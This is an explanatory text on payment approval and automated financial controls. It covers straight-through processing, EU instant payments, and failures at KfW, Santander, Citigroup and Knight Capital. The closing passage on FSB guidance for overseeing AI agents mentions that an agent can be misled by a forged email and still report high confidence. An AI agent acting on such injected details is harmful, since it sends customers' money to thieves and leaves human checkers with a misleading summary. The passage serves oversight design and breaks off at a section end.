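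How much another checker would speed up approvals depends on why they are waiting. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) analysed records of 225 production cases at a manufacturer. Active work took up only 6.81% of the total time. Of the waiting time, 57% occurred when the relevant employee was not on shift, 22% while work accumulated into batches, and only 4% because the employee was busy with earlier work. Payment departments may differ from this factory, but if their delays have similar causes, a checker who works different hours would shorten the wait more than another on the same shift.

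## Straight-through processing and the removal of manual approval

In the earlier example, the manufacturer would have someone approve its $240,000 wire but let payments below $100,000 go out unreviewed. Companies and banks handle such unreviewed payments by straight-through processing (STP). The trade-press article *Optimising efficiency* (The Global Treasurer, 2016) describes the aim of STP as automating the whole transaction, from initiation to settlement and reconciliation.

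People still exercise judgement under STP, but rarely about individual payments. They write the rules and approve suppliers' account numbers beforehand, then decide what to do with any payment that fails an automatic test.

### From invoice to settlement

Suppose the manufacturer owes its supplier $3,000 for a box of bearings. The supplier sends the invoice as a data file with separate fields for the order number, quantity, price and amount due. The price is always in the same place, so software doesn't have to work out which number it is, as it would with a scanned letter.

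The manufacturer's software first checks that each field contains a possible value, so it rejects a payment dated 31 June. It can also test a European account number, because the standard format, the IBAN, includes two check digits. The software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A with 10, B with 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. Mistyping one digit changes the number by d × 10ᵏ, where d is between 1 and 9. This is never a multiple of 97, so the test catches every such error. A checker comparing long numbers by eye is unlikely to do as well. But the test cannot show who owns the account, so a thief's genuine account number will pass.

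Next the software fills in missing details, such as the supplier's bank code. IBM's *What is straight-through processing?* calls this step enrichment. The software then matches the invoice with the purchase order and receiving report, as a clerk would. Companies often allow a small tolerance so that rounding or a minor delivery charge does not hold up a payment. With a 2% tolerance, an invoice for $3,050 would pass against an order for $3,000, but one for $3,100 would not.

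The matched invoice must also meet the company's rules. These might require that the amount is below $100,000, that the account number has not changed in the past 90 days and that the company has not already paid an invoice with the same number. If the payment passes, the software releases it, and the bank runs its own automatic checks on funds, sanctions and fraud. After settlement, another program matches the debit on the bank statement with the entry in the ledger.

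A payment that fails any of these tests goes to an exception queue, where an employee can correct, approve or reject it. If the company ordered 400 bearings and received 380, the employee may call the warehouse before deciding what to pay.

### Judgement in the rules and the exceptions

A mistake in a rule can affect thousands of payments. Suppose the manufacturer pays 20,000 invoices a year averaging $3,000, and its suppliers learn about the 2% tolerance. If each adds 1.9% to every invoice, the company loses $1.14 million a year and the system flags no exceptions. A checker might also approve an extra $57 on one invoice, but she could notice that the same supplier overcharges every month.

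Changing the tolerance therefore has larger consequences than sending most payments, and it deserves a second approval. The same is true of changing a supplier's record, because STP will keep sending money to a false account number until someone complains. The FDIC advises that two people be involved in any change to a bank's master files, and this matters more once nobody reviews the payments that rely on those files.

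Payments in an exception queue are more likely to be wrong, so the reviewer has much more reason to look closely. In the earlier example, a checker read 10,000 payments, 50 of them wrong, and missed 10 errors. Suppose automatic rules instead send her 300 payments, including 40 of the wrong ones. About one in eight of the payments she reads is now wrong, rather than one in 200. If she misses two of the 40, the company sends 12 wrong payments, including the 10 that the rules failed to divert. That is two more than before, but she reviews only 3% as many payments.

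These figures are invented, and exceptions can be harder to handle than ordinary payments. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, for example, came from an exception that staff had to enter by hand. Employees who see only the exceptions may also lose their sense of what a normal payment looks like.

### What the STP rate measures

The straight-through processing (STP) rate is the percentage of transactions that go from start to finish without manual intervention. Experian's *What does straight through processing (STP) mean to you?*, a guide from a company that sells payment software, explains that each party defines the start and finish differently. For a clearing house, which passes payments between banks, the process starts when it receives the instruction from the payer's bank and finishes when it passes the instruction on. Deluxe's *What is straight-through processing?* instead uses the term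 for how far a company has automated its handling of the money it receives.

The table shows how the same 1,000 payments could produce five different rates. It uses invented figures and assumes that no payment needs more than one intervention.

| Who measures | What they count as manual | STP rate |
|---|---|---|
| The paying company | 300 payments that a second employee approved | 70% |
| Its bank | 20 payments with details that staff had to repair | 98% |
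| The clearing house | None | 100% |
| The suppliers | 100 payments that staff had to match with an invoice | 90% |
| Someone following every payment from end to end | All 420 | 58% |

The bank in this example can advertise a 98% rate even though its customer uses dual approval for nearly a third of the payments. A high rate is therefore poor evidence that a bank's customers have stopped approving payments. The rate is also a doubtful measure of quality, because a bank can raise it by weakening the rules that send payments to the exception queue.

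Small failure rates add up when a payment passes through several stages. IBM lists six: initiation, validation, enrichment, routing, fulfilment and settlement. If 98% of payments passed each stage without manual intervention and the failures were unrelated, only about 89% (0.98⁶) would pass all six.

Independent comparisons of the cost of manual and automated payments are hard to find. Wise's *A look back on Money 20/20 Europe 2024*, a blog post from a payments company, attributes to the BIS an estimate that 60% of cross-border payments between businesses need manual intervention, which can take 15 to 20 minutes. At the $60 an hour used earlier, each intervention would cost $15 to $20, or $9 to $12 averaged over all these payments. An executive quoted in Finextra's *Curbing the cost of payment failures with straight through processing* estimated that managing a failed payment could easily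 cost over $50, including fees and exchange-rate movements.

Companies that sell automation have an interest in making manual work look expensive. The $50 estimate also covers investigating and repairing payments that have gone wrong, which takes much longer than reviewing and approving a correct one. Much of the saving from STP may come from cleaner data, which a company could achieve without removing its approvals.

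### Volume, standards and shorter deadlines

A bank that handled a million payments a day and spent one minute approving each would need about 2,100 clerks working eight-hour shifts. Such volumes gave banks a reason to automate, and common standards made automation practical. When every bank used its own account numbers and message layouts, a clerk often had to interpret an instruction before the bank could act on it. With standard account numbers and a fixed field for each detail, the receiving bank's software can process a message from a bank it has never dealt with.

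Shorter deadlines have also given firms good reason to let software compare buyers' and sellers' records on the day of the trade. US share and bond trades have had to settle within one business day since May 2024, down from two, according to Acquire.fi's *Straight-Through Processing (STP)*, a vendor's glossary entry. If a buyer's records show a trade of 1,000 shares and the seller's show 100, staff who discover this the next morning now have only hours to resolve the discrepancy.

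### Ten seconds

Banks in Europe generally used to bundle transfers and submit them to a payment system at set times, which often left time for someone to stop a payment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the Instant Payments Regulation, removes that delay for instant transfers in euros. Any bank that offers ordinary euro transfers must also offer instant ones, at no higher charge. Euro-area banks have had to receive them since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. Banks in other EU countries have until January 2027 to start receiving them and July 2027 to start sending them.

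The payee must have the money within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account. The ten seconds include the time the bank spends on checks, according to the European Commission's *Q&As on IPR implementation* (2024), a set of staff answers without legal force. No bank employee could open, read and approve a transfer that quickly, let alone do so for every customer at any hour.

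The regulation's sanctions rules show how a human check can move from the payment to the customer. Banks used to compare the payer and payee of each transfer with sanctions lists, which produced very many false alarms. Staff could not investigate an alarm within the time limit for an instant transfer, so the bank rejected the payment. Banks must now check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and may not repeat that check during an instant transfer.

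A customer who shares a name with a sanctioned person might make 200 instant transfers a year. The old method could flag him 200 times, but under the new one the bank may have to clear him only once. The Commission expects the bank to suspend his instant transfers while it investigates. The bank must finish the investigation the same day, so it may need staff at weekends.

Fraud checks are harder to move in this way, because a customer with a clean record can still send money to a thief. Suppose a bank's software flags 100 transfers, four of them fraudulent. If these are ordinary transfers, the bank can hold them all while an employee investigates, but if they are instant, software has to approve or reject them. Rejecting all 100 would block 96 honest payments, and approving them all would send four payments to criminals.

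Companies can still use dual approval and take as long as they like over it. The Commission's answers confirm that the ten-second limit starts only after the customer has authorised the payment. If a maker enters a €240,000 transfer at 10 a.m. and the checker approves it at 3 p.m., the bank's ten seconds start at 3 p.m. The bank must also offer to check the payee's name before anyone authorises the transfer.

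Some details of the regulation make the company's own approval more important. A company can submit thousands of instant payments as one package, which the bank must start to unpack immediately, so one careless approval could quickly send them all. The regulation sets no maximum amount, whereas the industry's earlier scheme capped each transfer at €100,000. Customers can set their own limit, but the bank must let them raise it at once unless they have chosen a delay. A thief with a customer's login might therefore raise the limit and then send the money. A company could guard against this by requiring a second employee to approve any increase, if its bank's software allows that.

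Failed transfers may also need a fresh approval. One questioner told the Commission that a company with two authorisers might not be able to resubmit a payment in time, and proposed automatically converting failed instant transfers into ordinary ones. The Commission replied that the regulation does not provide for this.

### KfW's transfer to Lehman Brothers

On 15 September 2008, the German state development bank KfW sent more than €300 million to the US investment bank Lehman Brothers as part of a currency swap. Expatica's *‘Dumbest bank’ may charge staff over Lehman payment* reports Lehman should have sent $500 million in return. Lehman declared itself insolvent that day and never paid. Early news reports said KfW's automated payment had left a few hours before the declaration, but The Local's *Prosecutors drop investigation of 'Germany's stupidest bankers'* (2010) says it left 14 minutes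 afterwards.

Expatica's *A 300 million euro snafu* explains that banks often program swaps in advance so that they run without human intervention. Whoever approved KfW's swap with Lehman could consider only what they knew about Lehman at the time. By Sunday, Lehman's failure was the top news story in the world, according to DW's *Banking Blunder* (2008). Anyone at KfW with the authority to block payments to Lehman could have stopped the transfer between then and Monday, when the money was released and KfW could only join Lehman's other creditors.

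Accounts differ on why nobody stopped the payment. The newspaper Dawn reports that KfW had failed to refresh a check on its trading partners that would have blocked the payment. In a news report copied to the iTulip web forum (*Why are they throwing money away?*), a KfW spokesman says the bank could not halt the payment once someone had approved it. If he was right, the earlier approval prevented the bank from stopping the payment when circumstances changed.

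The Local's *KfW transfer to Lehman reportedly no mistake* (2008) summarises a very different account from the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which reported that KfW's bankers had seen Lehman's trouble coming over the weekend and consciously decided to go ahead with the payment. If so, asking the same people to approve it again on Monday would probably have changed nothing. KfW fired three directors. Prosecutors dropped their investigation in 2010 for lack of evidence, but that decision does not show which account is correct.

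Waiting a day would have cost little compared with the possible loss. At 5% annual interest, a day's interest on €320 million is about €44,000, so a delay was worthwhile if the chance of losing the payment exceeded about one in 7,300. This ignores legal costs and any money KfW might later recover. Holding the money might have put KfW in breach of its contract if Lehman had survived, which would raise that threshold, but by Sunday evening the chance of loss was surely far greater than one in 7,300.

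To prevent this loss, KfW needed an employee or a program to reconsider approved payments when news about the recipient changed, not someone to approve every swap payment. A company could build in this check by making approvals expire, so that a payment approved in June needs fresh confirmation before it goes out in September.

### Santander's duplicate payments

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's UK bank made about 75,000 payments twice. The one-off and scheduled payments came from some 2,000 business customers, and the duplicates totalled £130 million, according to Bloomberg's *Santander Rushes to Recoup £130 Million Mistakenly Paid Out to U.K. Accounts*. The bank blamed a "technical issue", and *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021) attributes the error to a scheduling problem. Neither explains why nothing blocked the second set of payments.

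Approving each payment individually would have been a poor remedy. A checker who spent a minute on each duplicate would have needed 1,250 hours to read them all. The duplicates averaged about £1,700, and each presumably had a genuine payee and the amount the customer had authorised. The checker could have recognised one only by looking up whether the bank had already made the same payment, which software can do much faster.

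Someone checking the total before release would have had a better chance of catching Santander UK's duplicate payments, because they should have seen either twice the expected amount or a second batch that nobody had ordered. RTÉ's *Santander UK hands out £130m in Christmas Day error* reports that the duplicates came from the bank's own reserves. Because customers' accounts had not funded them, a rule that held any outgoing batch larger than the matching customer debits might have stopped the payments even if nobody was at work on Christmas morning.

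After the money left, Santander had to contact the recipients' banks and sometimes the recipients themselves. KfW had an easier recovery in a later incident, when an employee misconfigured its systems and they overpaid. Dawn quotes the bank as saying that it found the error quickly and got the money back. In both cases the people who authorised the individual payments had done nothing wrong, so more care from them would not have helped.

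### Two explanations for removing approval

One explanation for the spread of STP is that approving routine payments achieved little. Another is that approval did prevent losses, but people accepted the extra losses in return for speed. The earlier break-even rule helps to separate the two. If w is the value of not having to wait, removing approval makes sense when

c + w > p × d × L.

If the first explanation is right, the loss that approval prevents (p × d × L) is smaller than the cost of the check (c), so removing approval makes sense even if speed is worth nothing. If the second is right, approval prevents more loss than it costs in staff time, and only the value of speed (w) justifies removing it.

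With the earlier figures of 1 in 10,000 for p, 0.5 for d and $5 for c, approving the $3,000 payment for bearings would prevent an average loss of 15 cents, which is less than the $5 the approval costs. The first explanation is therefore enough for payments like this one, which make up most of the work in many companies. Approving the $240,000 wire prevents an average loss of $12, so avoiding the wait would have to be worth more than $7 to justify removing the approval.

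The second explanation fits instant payments better, because the ten-second limit applies to suspicious transfers as well as routine ones. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that a payer might be unable to recover money sent through fraud or error, and required banks to have robust measures against both. Quoted in Brussels Signal's *EU gives banks just nine months to prepare for instant euro payments* (2024), Robert Coughlan of Accenture objected that the slower process had given customers a chance to reconsider and stop a payment.

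European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* reports that the European Banking Authority found the risk of fraud to be up to ten times higher in instant transfers than in standard ones. That comparison does not show how much fraud the time limit causes, because criminals prefer fast payments and some would presumably have used ordinary transfers if instant ones had not existed.

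It is also hard to say how much customers value the speed. Instant payments made up only 11% of EU credit transfers in late 2021, according to the think tank cep's policy brief *Instant Payments*, and Brussels Signal reports that many payments experts doubted there was much demand. But at least a third of payment providers did not offer instant transfers when the EU drafted the regulation, and some others charged extra, so the low use is weak evidence that customers did not want them.

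Whoever decides to remove manual approval may not bear all the costs, as with approval thresholds. A bank that stops reviewing suspicious transfers saves the whole cost of the reviews, but a customer who authorised a payment to a thief may bear much of the loss.

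## Automated limits, warnings, delays and reconciliation

When a company stops having a second person approve each payment, other controls do part of that person's job. Software refuses some transactions, warns about others and holds a few for investigation, and someone reconciles the accounts afterwards. These controls are cheap enough to apply to every payment, but each misses some kinds of bad payment. For example, a size limit will stop a $240 million payment but not a $240,000 payment to the wrong account.

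Some of the most detailed public evidence on how they perform comes from stock trading, where regulators investigated two expensive failures.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

A hard block is a limit that the user cannot override. If the manufacturer sets one at $1 million, its software will not send $2,400,000 to the parts supplier, even if the maker is sure the amount is right. A soft block is a warning that the user can dismiss. If the manufacturer sets one at $300,000, the maker has to confirm a $310,000 payment but can do so with one click.

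A hard block has to be set higher than the largest payment the company might legitimately make, so it misses many errors. If the manufacturer sometimes pays $900,000, a $1 million hard block will not stop the maker from sending $900,000 instead of $90,000. A soft block can be set much lower because staff can dismiss a false alarm with one click, but if they see the warning every day, they may dismiss it out of habit.

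### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company made an error while trying to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. Two British regulators later fined the company: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the error almost minute by minute.

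The trader could enter either the basket's value in dollars or the number of units of a share index, and typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader then looked at a field that normally shows the basket's value. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This was close enough to the expected figure that the trader carried on. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. The software would have been safer if it had shown an error message when the price was missing.

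A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The only warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because of the failed feed. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that did show the total, about $196 billion.

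| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Began trading, then suspended automatically | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value, but they applied to each company's shares separately. The main limit was $2 billion per order, and the average order was about $1.3 billion. With 349 orders, that limit would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion.

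Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had no such block. The FCA concluded that it would have cancelled every order. Typing the dollar value in the wrong field multiplies the basket by more than 7,600, so a $4 billion limit would catch the same mistake on any intended basket above about $530,000. But a trader who typed $580 million instead of $58 million would get only a soft warning, from a separate $100 million limit.

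A limit set relative to the market can be tighter. London already had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to an exchange, and these orders went through a trading algorithm. The FCA found that extending the block to them would also have cancelled the whole basket.

The algorithm itself greatly limited the damage by spreading the sales over the rest of the day. In about 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Traders use such algorithms to get a better price, but here the slow pace also left time to notice the mistake.

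The people responsible for monitoring did not notice the problem. The usual team was on leave, and the covering team did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were meanwhile phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

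The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking a junior colleague's booking of the client's side of the trade. The risk system showed a quickly growing $800 million short position, when it should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion in shares. The trader cancelled the orders three minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two fines came to £61.6 million.

### Changing or disabling a limit

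A hard block offers little protection if people can change it without approval. In another Citigroup system, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of quotes between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval from a risk committee. The PRA reports that they did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most probably did no harm, but nobody independent had judged whether those 31 were sensible. A second approval is more useful on a limit change than on a single trade because the limit applies to many trades, just as an invoice tolerance applies to many invoices.

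Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. If the firm had made the increase expire after three months, someone would have had to justify keeping it.

A firm can also disable a control by accident. In 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks that another system also performed, and a software bug disabled its control against duplicate orders too. In May it sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock, more than a million in total. The exchange noticed the problem, but the staff monitoring the algorithm did not, because their alerts came from the disabled control. Regularly sending a test order that the control should reject would have shown that it no longer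 worked.

Soft blocks rely on the user to decide whether to override them, so they need a different kind of supervision. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody was reviewing these overrides in its European share-trading systems, including the one the trader used in 2022. A trader involved in an earlier incident had said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. By counting overrides, managers could have seen how often traders were dismissing the pop-up.

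### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which describes the incident, is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that activated the new code had once switched on Power Peg, so the same customer order ran the new code on seven servers and the old code on the eighth.

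Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders were full. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders.

Staff could have caught the mistake earlier. From about 8 a.m. the system sent them 97 automatic emails with the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

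A person could not have approved each trade, because trades were arriving at about 1,500 a second. But the SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A second technician would only have had to compare eight servers, and this would not have delayed any trades.

### The market access rule

The SEC had already required brokers to guard against this kind of failure. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to do two things automatically:

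- prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, in total, for each customer and for the firm itself
- prevent erroneous orders, including those with an unreasonable price or size and those that appear to be duplicates.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to anything that could stop trading. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and could not halt the orders.

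Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second and $100 million after about 40 seconds. The account also held positions from other sources, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have interrupted normal trading. But even a stop at $100 million would have limited the loss to roughly $7 million, assuming the loss grew in proportion to the positions.

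Knight also had no check at the point where orders left the router. If a customer wants to buy Q shares and the router's smaller orders buy q₁, q₂ and so on, the total should never exceed Q:

q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ Q.

Software that enforced this rule could have stopped the excess orders without detecting the old code or the missed server. Most of Knight's controls applied before orders reached the router, so they could not catch an error the router introduced.

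The legal duty did not ensure that Knight had working controls. When the rule took effect, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Scoring unusual payments

Fixed limits treat every customer alike. An anomaly score instead measures how far a payment departs from what is normal for that customer. A simple version is

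z = (x − m) / s,

where x is the amount, m is the average of past payments and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the manufacturer's payments to its supplier average $230,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. The $240,000 payment scores 0.5. If the maker adds a zero by mistake, the score is 108.5, even if $2,400,000 is below the company's hard block.

A redirected payment of $240,000 would also score 0.5, because the thief asks for the exact amount the company owes. Banks therefore combine many features, such as a new account number, an odd hour or an unfamiliar device. The combined score may catch this fraud, but it will also flag suppliers who really have changed banks.

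The bank must choose the score at which it acts. The table uses invented figures for a million payments, 100 of them fraudulent.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| High | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |

Even with the high threshold, 25 honest customers face questions for every fraud flagged. Checking flagged payments is still a much better use of an investigator's time than reading payments at random, where one in 10,000 is bad. Under the earlier break-even rule, a $5 check that stopped half of bad payments was worth making only above $100,000, but among flagged payments it is worth making above $260. If phoning the customer raises the cost to $50, the threshold is still only $2,600. However, 60 frauds go out with no human check.

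### Delaying a suspect payment

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have had more time to investigate alerts. They can delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. Most payments go through as usual, so the rule works like an approval gate that applies only to suspicious payments.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the limits on this power. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates. A bank that receives an order on Monday must establish its grounds for a delay by the end of Tuesday, and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday. It may use the time only to contact the payer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, to decide whether to pay. Once the bank establishes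 that the payment should go ahead, it must send the money immediately.

A high anomaly score alone does not justify delaying a payment. The FCA points out that even customers with predictable habits sometimes make unusual payments, so an unusual payment is only a reason to enquire further. The bank needs a factual basis for its suspicion, but not proof.

Delays can harm honest customers, so the bank must normally tell the payer why it is holding the money and cover any resulting interest or charges, such as a late-payment fee. It does not have to compensate for wider losses, such as a missed investment. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the power will not apply to them. A company in the manufacturer's position should think carefully before agreeing to this, because four days is plenty of time to phone a supplier.

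A delay is useful only if someone learns something during it. Some victims trust the criminal more than the bank and may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses. Firms raised this problem during the FCA's consultation, and the final guidance confirms that a bank can also try to talk the customer out of paying.

There is little evidence yet on how well the power works. A member of Parliament asked how often banks used it in 2025 and how much fraud it interrupted. Blake (2026, *Payments*) replied in June that the Treasury does not collect this data. The FCA said in 2024 that it would gather information from firms before proposing permanent monitoring, but there appear to be no published figures on how many payments banks delayed or how many of those were legitimate.

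### Recall and reimbursement

After a payment leaves an account, the payer's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money. This request, called a recall, usually works only if the money is still in the recipient's account. Reimbursement does not depend on finding the money, because someone else compensates the victim. Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money.

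Making firms reimburse fraud victims can encourage them to prevent fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), compared losses in April to December 2023 with those in October 2024 to June 2025. Losses from comparable scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year.

The reimbursement rule and the power to delay payments began within a month of each other, and the evaluation did not cover the delay power. Frontier Economics credits much of the fall in fraud to reimbursement, partly because the firms with the worst fraud rates, which had the strongest new incentive to improve, improved most. That is suggestive, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next.

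Some criminals may also have moved to frauds the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scams involving international payments rose by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net fall would be only £34 million, which is less than the extra £44 million to £56 million a year that Frontier Economics estimates firms spent on prevention and administration. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, says the evaluation under-reports slow scams. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening.

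Reported reimbursement rates differ because they cover different losses. Frontier Economics found that victims got back 65% of all APP losses by value, up from 54%. *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* gives a rate of 88% for losses covered by the rule in its first ten months. The manufacturer could not expect reimbursement at either rate, since UK Finance lists business payments among those outside the scheme.

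### Reconciliation

Reconciliation can reveal errors that nobody foresaw, as it did with the Revlon payment. The Citigroup trader reconciled informally by looking at the risk system.

The comparison has to be detailed enough to catch errors that cancel out. If the manufacturer overpays one supplier by $10,000 and underpays another by the same amount, the total will be correct. Knight's unwanted positions also partly cancelled out. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell, so a check on the net total would have shown only about $350 million.

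A monthly statement from the real supplier will show that the $240,000 is still unpaid, but comparing payments with the company's own ledger will not expose a false supplier record.

How much reconciliation saves depends on whether the loss is still growing. Comparing records hourly instead of daily after settlement can greatly reduce the loss from a fault that repeats itself, but it hardly helps with a single wire that nobody can recall.

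### Before, during and after the loss

The same control can prevent a loss, limit it or merely reveal it, depending on when it acts and whether it can stop anything.

| Control | Effect on the loss | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block on one transaction | Prevents it | The error is below the limit |
| Soft block | Prevents it if the user heeds the warning | The user clicks through |
| Delay after an anomaly score | Prevents it if the enquiry finds new evidence | The fraud looks normal, or the victim insists |
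| Limit on the running total, with an automatic stop | Caps it | Someone sets the limit too high |
| Reconciliation before more money leaves | Limits it | The check covers only totals |
| Reconciliation after settlement | Reveals it | Both records contain the error |
| Recall or reimbursement | Recovers it or moves it to someone else | The money has gone, or the payment is not covered |

If a fault costs r dollars an hour and takes t₁ hours to notice and another t₂ hours to stop, the loss is r × (t₁ + t₂). Suppose the manufacturer's software starts sending duplicate payments at 6 p.m., at a rate of $400,000 an hour. If an employee reconciles the accounts at 9 a.m. and stops the payments at once, the manufacturer loses $6 million. Hourly reconciliation by software does not reduce that loss if the software only sends an email that the employee reads at 9 a.m. If the software can halt payments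 itself, the loss is about $400,000.

A hard block when the day's total reaches $1 million would stop the duplicates after two and a half hours, even if the reconciliation failed. It would also stop genuine payments on a busy day, so the company needs a way to raise the limit, and a second person should approve the increase.

None of this would stop a single $240,000 payment to a thief's account, so the company still needs a callback before it pays into any changed account.

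## Human approval of AI agents in financial firms

Financial firms have begun to use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active use of agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). That figure combines 29% who were running pilots with 23% who had moved beyond pilots. It does not measure how many of these agents can move money.

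Banks seem cautious about letting agents work unattended. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run by themselves for hours. But Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has issued guidance on how firms should supervise AI agents. It published a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final text on 15 October. Both versions recommend human approval for some agent actions, but neither is binding.

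### The June draft

The draft, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), contains 12 practices, one of which covers human oversight. For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money, it suggests these controls:

- human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment
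- an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

The FSB lets each firm set the value. The passage also does not specify whether "dual authorisation" means two people or one person and the agent. If a bank counts the agent as one of the two, only one person looks at the payment.

A person who executes a payment that an AI agent drafted becomes the maker, but she may add little protection if she copies the details from the draft. If the agent took a thief's account number from a forged email, she will type the same number. She is more likely to catch a mistake if she works from the invoice and the existing supplier record.

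The draft also recommends human approval for other high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if the people responsible have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Checkers lack the ability if they see only the agent's summary, and they lack the incentive if their bonuses depend on clearing 120 payments an hour.

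### Six forms of oversight

The FSB describes six forms of human oversight, most of which resemble controls that banks already use for payments.

| FSB's term | What people do | Similar payment control |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Maker-checker |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software | Fraud alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | Exception queue |
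| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | Approval thresholds and hard blocks |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Halting a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against a decision | Disputing a payment |

The FSB thinks approval of every decision may suit tasks where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. It associates human-in-command oversight with highly autonomous systems such as agents. A firm can combine the two by letting an agent do most of its work alone and requiring approval for selected actions.

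Having a person approve every action would quickly use up the time that an agent saves. If an agent took one action a minute for eight hours, and each took a minute to review, a reviewer would spend the whole day on 480 approvals. A bank with ten such agents would need ten reviewers. The FSB accepts that software may have to do some of the continuous monitoring, but the firm and the people responsible remain accountable for the result.

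Human-on-the-loop oversight can also miss errors that a second approver might catch. The FSB lists a low confidence score as one example of when to intervene. This would help with a blurred invoice, where the agent may give a low score to a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It would help much less with a convincing forged email, because an agent that accepts the email may give the payment a high score.

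### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The draft suggested that firms adapt their human resources processes to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". This comparison is partly useful. An employee has her own login, limited permissions and a manager responsible for her work, and the draft similarly recommended giving each agent its own identifier and only the permissions it needs.

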